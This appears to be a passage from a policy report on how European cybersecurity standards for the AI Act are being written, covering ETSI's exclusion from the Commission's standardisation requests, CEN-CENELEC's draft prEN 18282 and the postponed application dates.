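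TS 104 216 is potentially more important because it is meant to explain how to assess a system against the standard. The September 2025 draft already referred to it, but techUK reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. A May 2026 catalogue of the committee's publications also omitted it, although the catalogue had other gaps. For at least its first weeks, the standard therefore referred readers to an assessment method that ETSI had not finished.

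Even a good method would assess a system at only one point in time. When ETSI (2026) launched TS 104 008, another committee's specification for continuous, automated assessment, it argued that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. EN 304 223 does require organisations to check their data again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, and to revisit their threat modelling when a new or changed setting creates security risks. But ETSI only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests, so a developer could skip those tests and still comply with that provision.

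## Who writes the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. High-risk systems include software for sensitive decisions about people, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Providers, the organisations that put these systems on the market or into service under their own name, have to choose protection that suits the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

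- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component
- adversarial examples, or inputs that trick the model into a mistake
- confidentiality attacks, for example to extract private training data
- flaws in the model itself.

The Act doesn't specify how much protection is enough, and a harmonised standard is supposed to fill that gap. The Commission requested one from CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023 (request M/593). ETSI announced TC SAI almost five months later, too late for the committee's new status to make ETSI part of that request.

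### How ETSI dropped out of the request

The first draft of the standardisation request, which CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request* dates to 20 May 2022, included ETSI. Table.Media's *AI* (2022) reported that all three European standardisation organisations were to write the standards. Lindsay Frost, who chaired ETSI's coordination group on AI, told members that all three considered the work within their competence. Frost's *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022) said that ETSI's technical committees would carry out its share. ETSI therefore already had a way to answer the request without its industry group.

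The European Commission named only CEN and CENELEC as addressees in its next draft, the *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (5 December 2022). The draft still required them to consult ETSI on the cybersecurity standard, the security aspects of the other standards, and any specifications for particular kinds of AI system. If the organisations could not agree on ETSI's contribution, CEN and CENELEC had to explain why in their work programme.

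The articles of the final request omitted this duty to consult. In recital 16 of the German text, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the European Commission acknowledges ETSI's expertise in security and calls for the standards to take appropriate account of its work. CEN and CENELEC had to include this in their plans and reports where relevant.

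CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish by 30 April 2025, but reported significant delays in September 2024. In January 2025, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* again named only these two bodies in its title. On 23 June 2025, the Commission adopted the new request, M/613, which legally repealed and replaced M/593, although iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *M/613* calls it an amendment. M/613 set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after its adoption.

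The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is still addressed to CEN and CENELEC. Under Annex II, the standards "shall take into account, where appropriate, work produced by" ETSI. The annex mentions security, specifications for particular systems or sectors, and testing. Under the same annex, CEN and CENELEC "shall endeavour to establish appropriate modes of cooperation with ETSI".

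This wording gives ETSI no control over the text. CEN and CENELEC decide what is appropriate, and they only have to try to cooperate with ETSI. By June 2025, TC SAI had existed for 18 months and had published its baseline security specification, so the Commission could have added ETSI to the request if it had only been waiting for a suitable committee. The Commission described M/613 as a continuation of existing work, and may not have wanted to add a third organisation to a project that was already late.

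### Why the Commission left ETSI out

Neither request explains the omission. Recital 7 of M/593 notes that CEN and CENELEC considered the work within their competence, but ETSI had said the same in 2022.

The Commission distrusts ETSI. In its 2022 strategy, it complained about the voting power of multinationals. Hennessy and Mügge note in *European standardization in flux* that it also threatened to consider changing the law if governance did not improve.

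ETSI also had a dispute over Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, with Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner who later signed M/593. According to European Business Review, ETSI had turned down a request about including Galileo in smartphones, and Breton blamed "undue influence" from non-European companies. ETSI's Director-General, Jorge Romero, said the reasons were scope and timing, and that ETSI had refused no other request in over 30 years.

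Commentators have inferred the link between these complaints and the AI request. The trade publication ActuIA connected the December 2022 draft with criticism of foreign influence in ETSI and ETSI's slow governance review. Hennessy and Mügge go further and write that the Commission "deliberately demoted" ETSI. They base much of their article on official documents and off-the-record interviews, but cite a news report for this claim. Their reading is plausible, but the Commission has not confirmed it in either request.

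The German digital industry association Bitkom tried to change the Commission's mind while the request was still a draft. Bitkom (2022) argued that the new EU law on standardisation would soon give national bodies control over requested work, and that ETSI had already prepared the necessary rule changes. It said the Commission could include ETSI on condition that ETSI adopted those changes. Bitkom also warned that leaving ETSI out would exclude the telecoms industry, or force its companies to pay for work in other organisations. Bitkom was not neutral, since its members include "almost all global players", but its proposed condition would have addressed much of the Commission's complaint.

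In May 2023, the Commission still had some reason for caution because the new decision-making rules did not apply until July. By June 2025, the rules had applied for almost two years, so the old complaint is a much weaker explanation for M/613.

Giving the work to CEN and CENELEC did not keep large companies out either. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, but Hennessy and Mügge report that many of these experts come from Big Tech, and that civil society groups accuse these companies of taking over the process. The European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency.

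A more practical reason may be that CEN and CENELEC were ready first. They had set up JTC 21 in June 2021, according to the European Commission, almost a year before the first draft request.

### What TC SAI did instead

TC SAI has contact with JTC 21 through a "mode-4" agreement, which lets ETSI nominate experts to attend related JTC 21 meetings and vice versa. ETSI (2025) describes the arrangement in TR 104 065, the committee's comparison of the AI Act with ETSI's work. Apart from this report, TC SAI had opened no work items specifically on the Act and had none on the Commission's request. ETSI acknowledged that it was "not active in preparing" harmonised standards.

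ETSI first searched the Act for "standard" and "shall", which appear 109 and 888 times, and used what it called "crude filtering" to set aside duties that were not for standards bodies. It then went through the Act article by article and listed relevant work from across ETSI. Finally, it started from TC SAI's documents and matched them to the articles.

ETSI found relevant documents of its own for most of the technical requirements on high-risk systems. It matched Article 13, on transparency, with its explicability specification; Article 10, on data, with its reports on supply chains and traceability; and Article 15 with seven of the 13 principles in its baseline security specification.

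It also found gaps in ETSI's work. ETSI had only an "initial requirement" on ways to measure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its AI documents did not specifically cover the duty to keep records for ten years, and work on incident reporting had just begun. ETSI also warned that the human oversight rules in Article 14 might keep some AI agents off the market. It was studying whether methods from functional safety could allow "reasonable oversight" without a person directly involved in the system's operation.

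The comparison is too coarse to show whether a company that follows ETSI's documents would comply with the Act. ETSI matched several documents, including its reports on deepfakes and hardware, to the Act as a whole, and did not test its own requirements against each paragraph of Article 15. It warned that a match does not guarantee conformity. The report containing the comparison was supposed to identify gaps and ways to fill them, but the only point ETSI labelled as a recommendation was about energy efficiency.

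ETSI hoped that JTC 21 would at least cite its specifications. In November 2025, Hennessy and Mügge counted 56 ETSI standards on AI, published or in development. As far as they knew, none was due to become a harmonised standard under the request, while 31 of JTC 21's 40 projects were.

### The standard JTC 21 is writing

The requested cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a draft. JTC 21's working group 5 is responsible for it, and a project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, gives 2 October 2024 as the start date. The draft's contents page and introduction appear in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. They set out a process that runs roughly as follows:

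1. Describe how and where the system operates, and which assets need protection.
2. Identify vulnerabilities specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Decide which risks are relevant, as part of the system's overall risk management.
5. Choose and apply measures against those risks.
6. Test the system.
7. Document the results.

The chapter on measures closely follows Article 15(5). For each of the five problems, it has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. A further clause covers threats to generative AI.

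JTC 21 promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. But the clause on acceptance criteria for tests takes up only part of a page, so it probably leaves most thresholds to the provider. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use a different one and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

The standard may not cover all of Article 15(5). M/613 requires it to "comprehensively cover all elements" of the paragraph, but the draft deals only with security problems specific to AI. For example, an attacker could steal an administrator's password and use it to change a recruitment system's outputs without poisoning its data or fooling its model. Article 15(5) arguably covers this attack, but JTC 21 leaves such conventional security to other standards. If the standard does not cover a relevant requirement, M/613 requires CEN and CENELEC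 to list it in Annex ZA, which maps the standard's clauses to the law.

The draft went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than originally planned. In Germany, the comment period ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The iTeh catalogue still lists the draft at the enquiry stage, with no result given and publication planned for 12 January 2027.

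CEN and CENELEC could save time by skipping the final formal vote on prEN 18282. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes an exceptional procedure, introduced in October 2025, that allows this for delayed AI standards if the enquiry is positive. JTC 21 would then deal with the comments in the next version, so the first edition could come out with problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

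### How it compares with EN 304 223

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, whether or not they are high-risk | High-risk AI systems; providers of other systems can also use it |
| Threats | Conventional and AI-specific | AI-specific only |
| Tests | Security testing, with no pass mark | Tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and exploitation of the model, plus red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
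| Who must act | Developers, system operators and data custodians; one duty for end-users | Mainly the provider |
| Annex ZA | None | Included |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | None as a draft; presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers, once the Commission cites it |

EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and will not unless the EU takes a further official step. The Commission cannot cite it in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard because ETSI did not write it at the Commission's request. The Commission could request a standard from ETSI and cite the result. It could also use parts of the text in "common specifications", rules that Article 41 allows it to adopt itself. CEN and CENELEC could use parts of the text too, but the presumption would then come from their standard.

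A provider can still use EN 304 223 as evidence that its system is secure, but it has to make its own case for each requirement. If it followed a cited standard instead, authorities would have to show that the product does not comply. Calling a specification "aligned with the EU AI Act", as ETSI did when it launched its specification on continuous assessment in January 2026, does not change who has the burden of proof.

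### A different result under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Commission did include ETSI in its 2025 request for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers much of the software sold in the EU. In August 2026, ETSI's TC CYBER put forward 17 draft standards for particular kinds of product, such as browsers, password managers and operating systems. TC CYBER has the same status as TC SAI, so the difference comes from which organisations the Commission chose to ask.

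Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act also gives ETSI an indirect route to the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system falls under both laws, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 when:

1. the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements,
2. the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that Act's requirements, and
3. the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

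This shortcut does not apply to accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 also covers. Because of the last condition, a manufacturer still has to deal with attacks such as data poisoning, so a general standard for operating systems would not be enough by itself.

TC CYBER's standards could help with the conventional security that prEN 18282 leaves out. But few high-risk AI systems are browsers or password managers, so the 17 drafts will directly help only a small share of providers. TC SAI has no apparent formal role in the drafts.

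### The postponed deadlines

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to link the start dates to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, then postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

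If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282 on 12 January 2027, providers of recruitment software will have less than 11 months to apply it. They will have even less time to rely on the presumption of conformity, because the Commission first has to assess and cite the standard.

M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the planned publication date. Another delay could force the Commission to extend or replace the request, giving it another chance to name ETSI. Preiss and Newman (2026), in *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples with standards gap*, reported in June that ETSI's head, Jan Ellsberger, was seeking a larger role in AI, which suggests that the Commission had not yet given ETSI a request under the AI Act.
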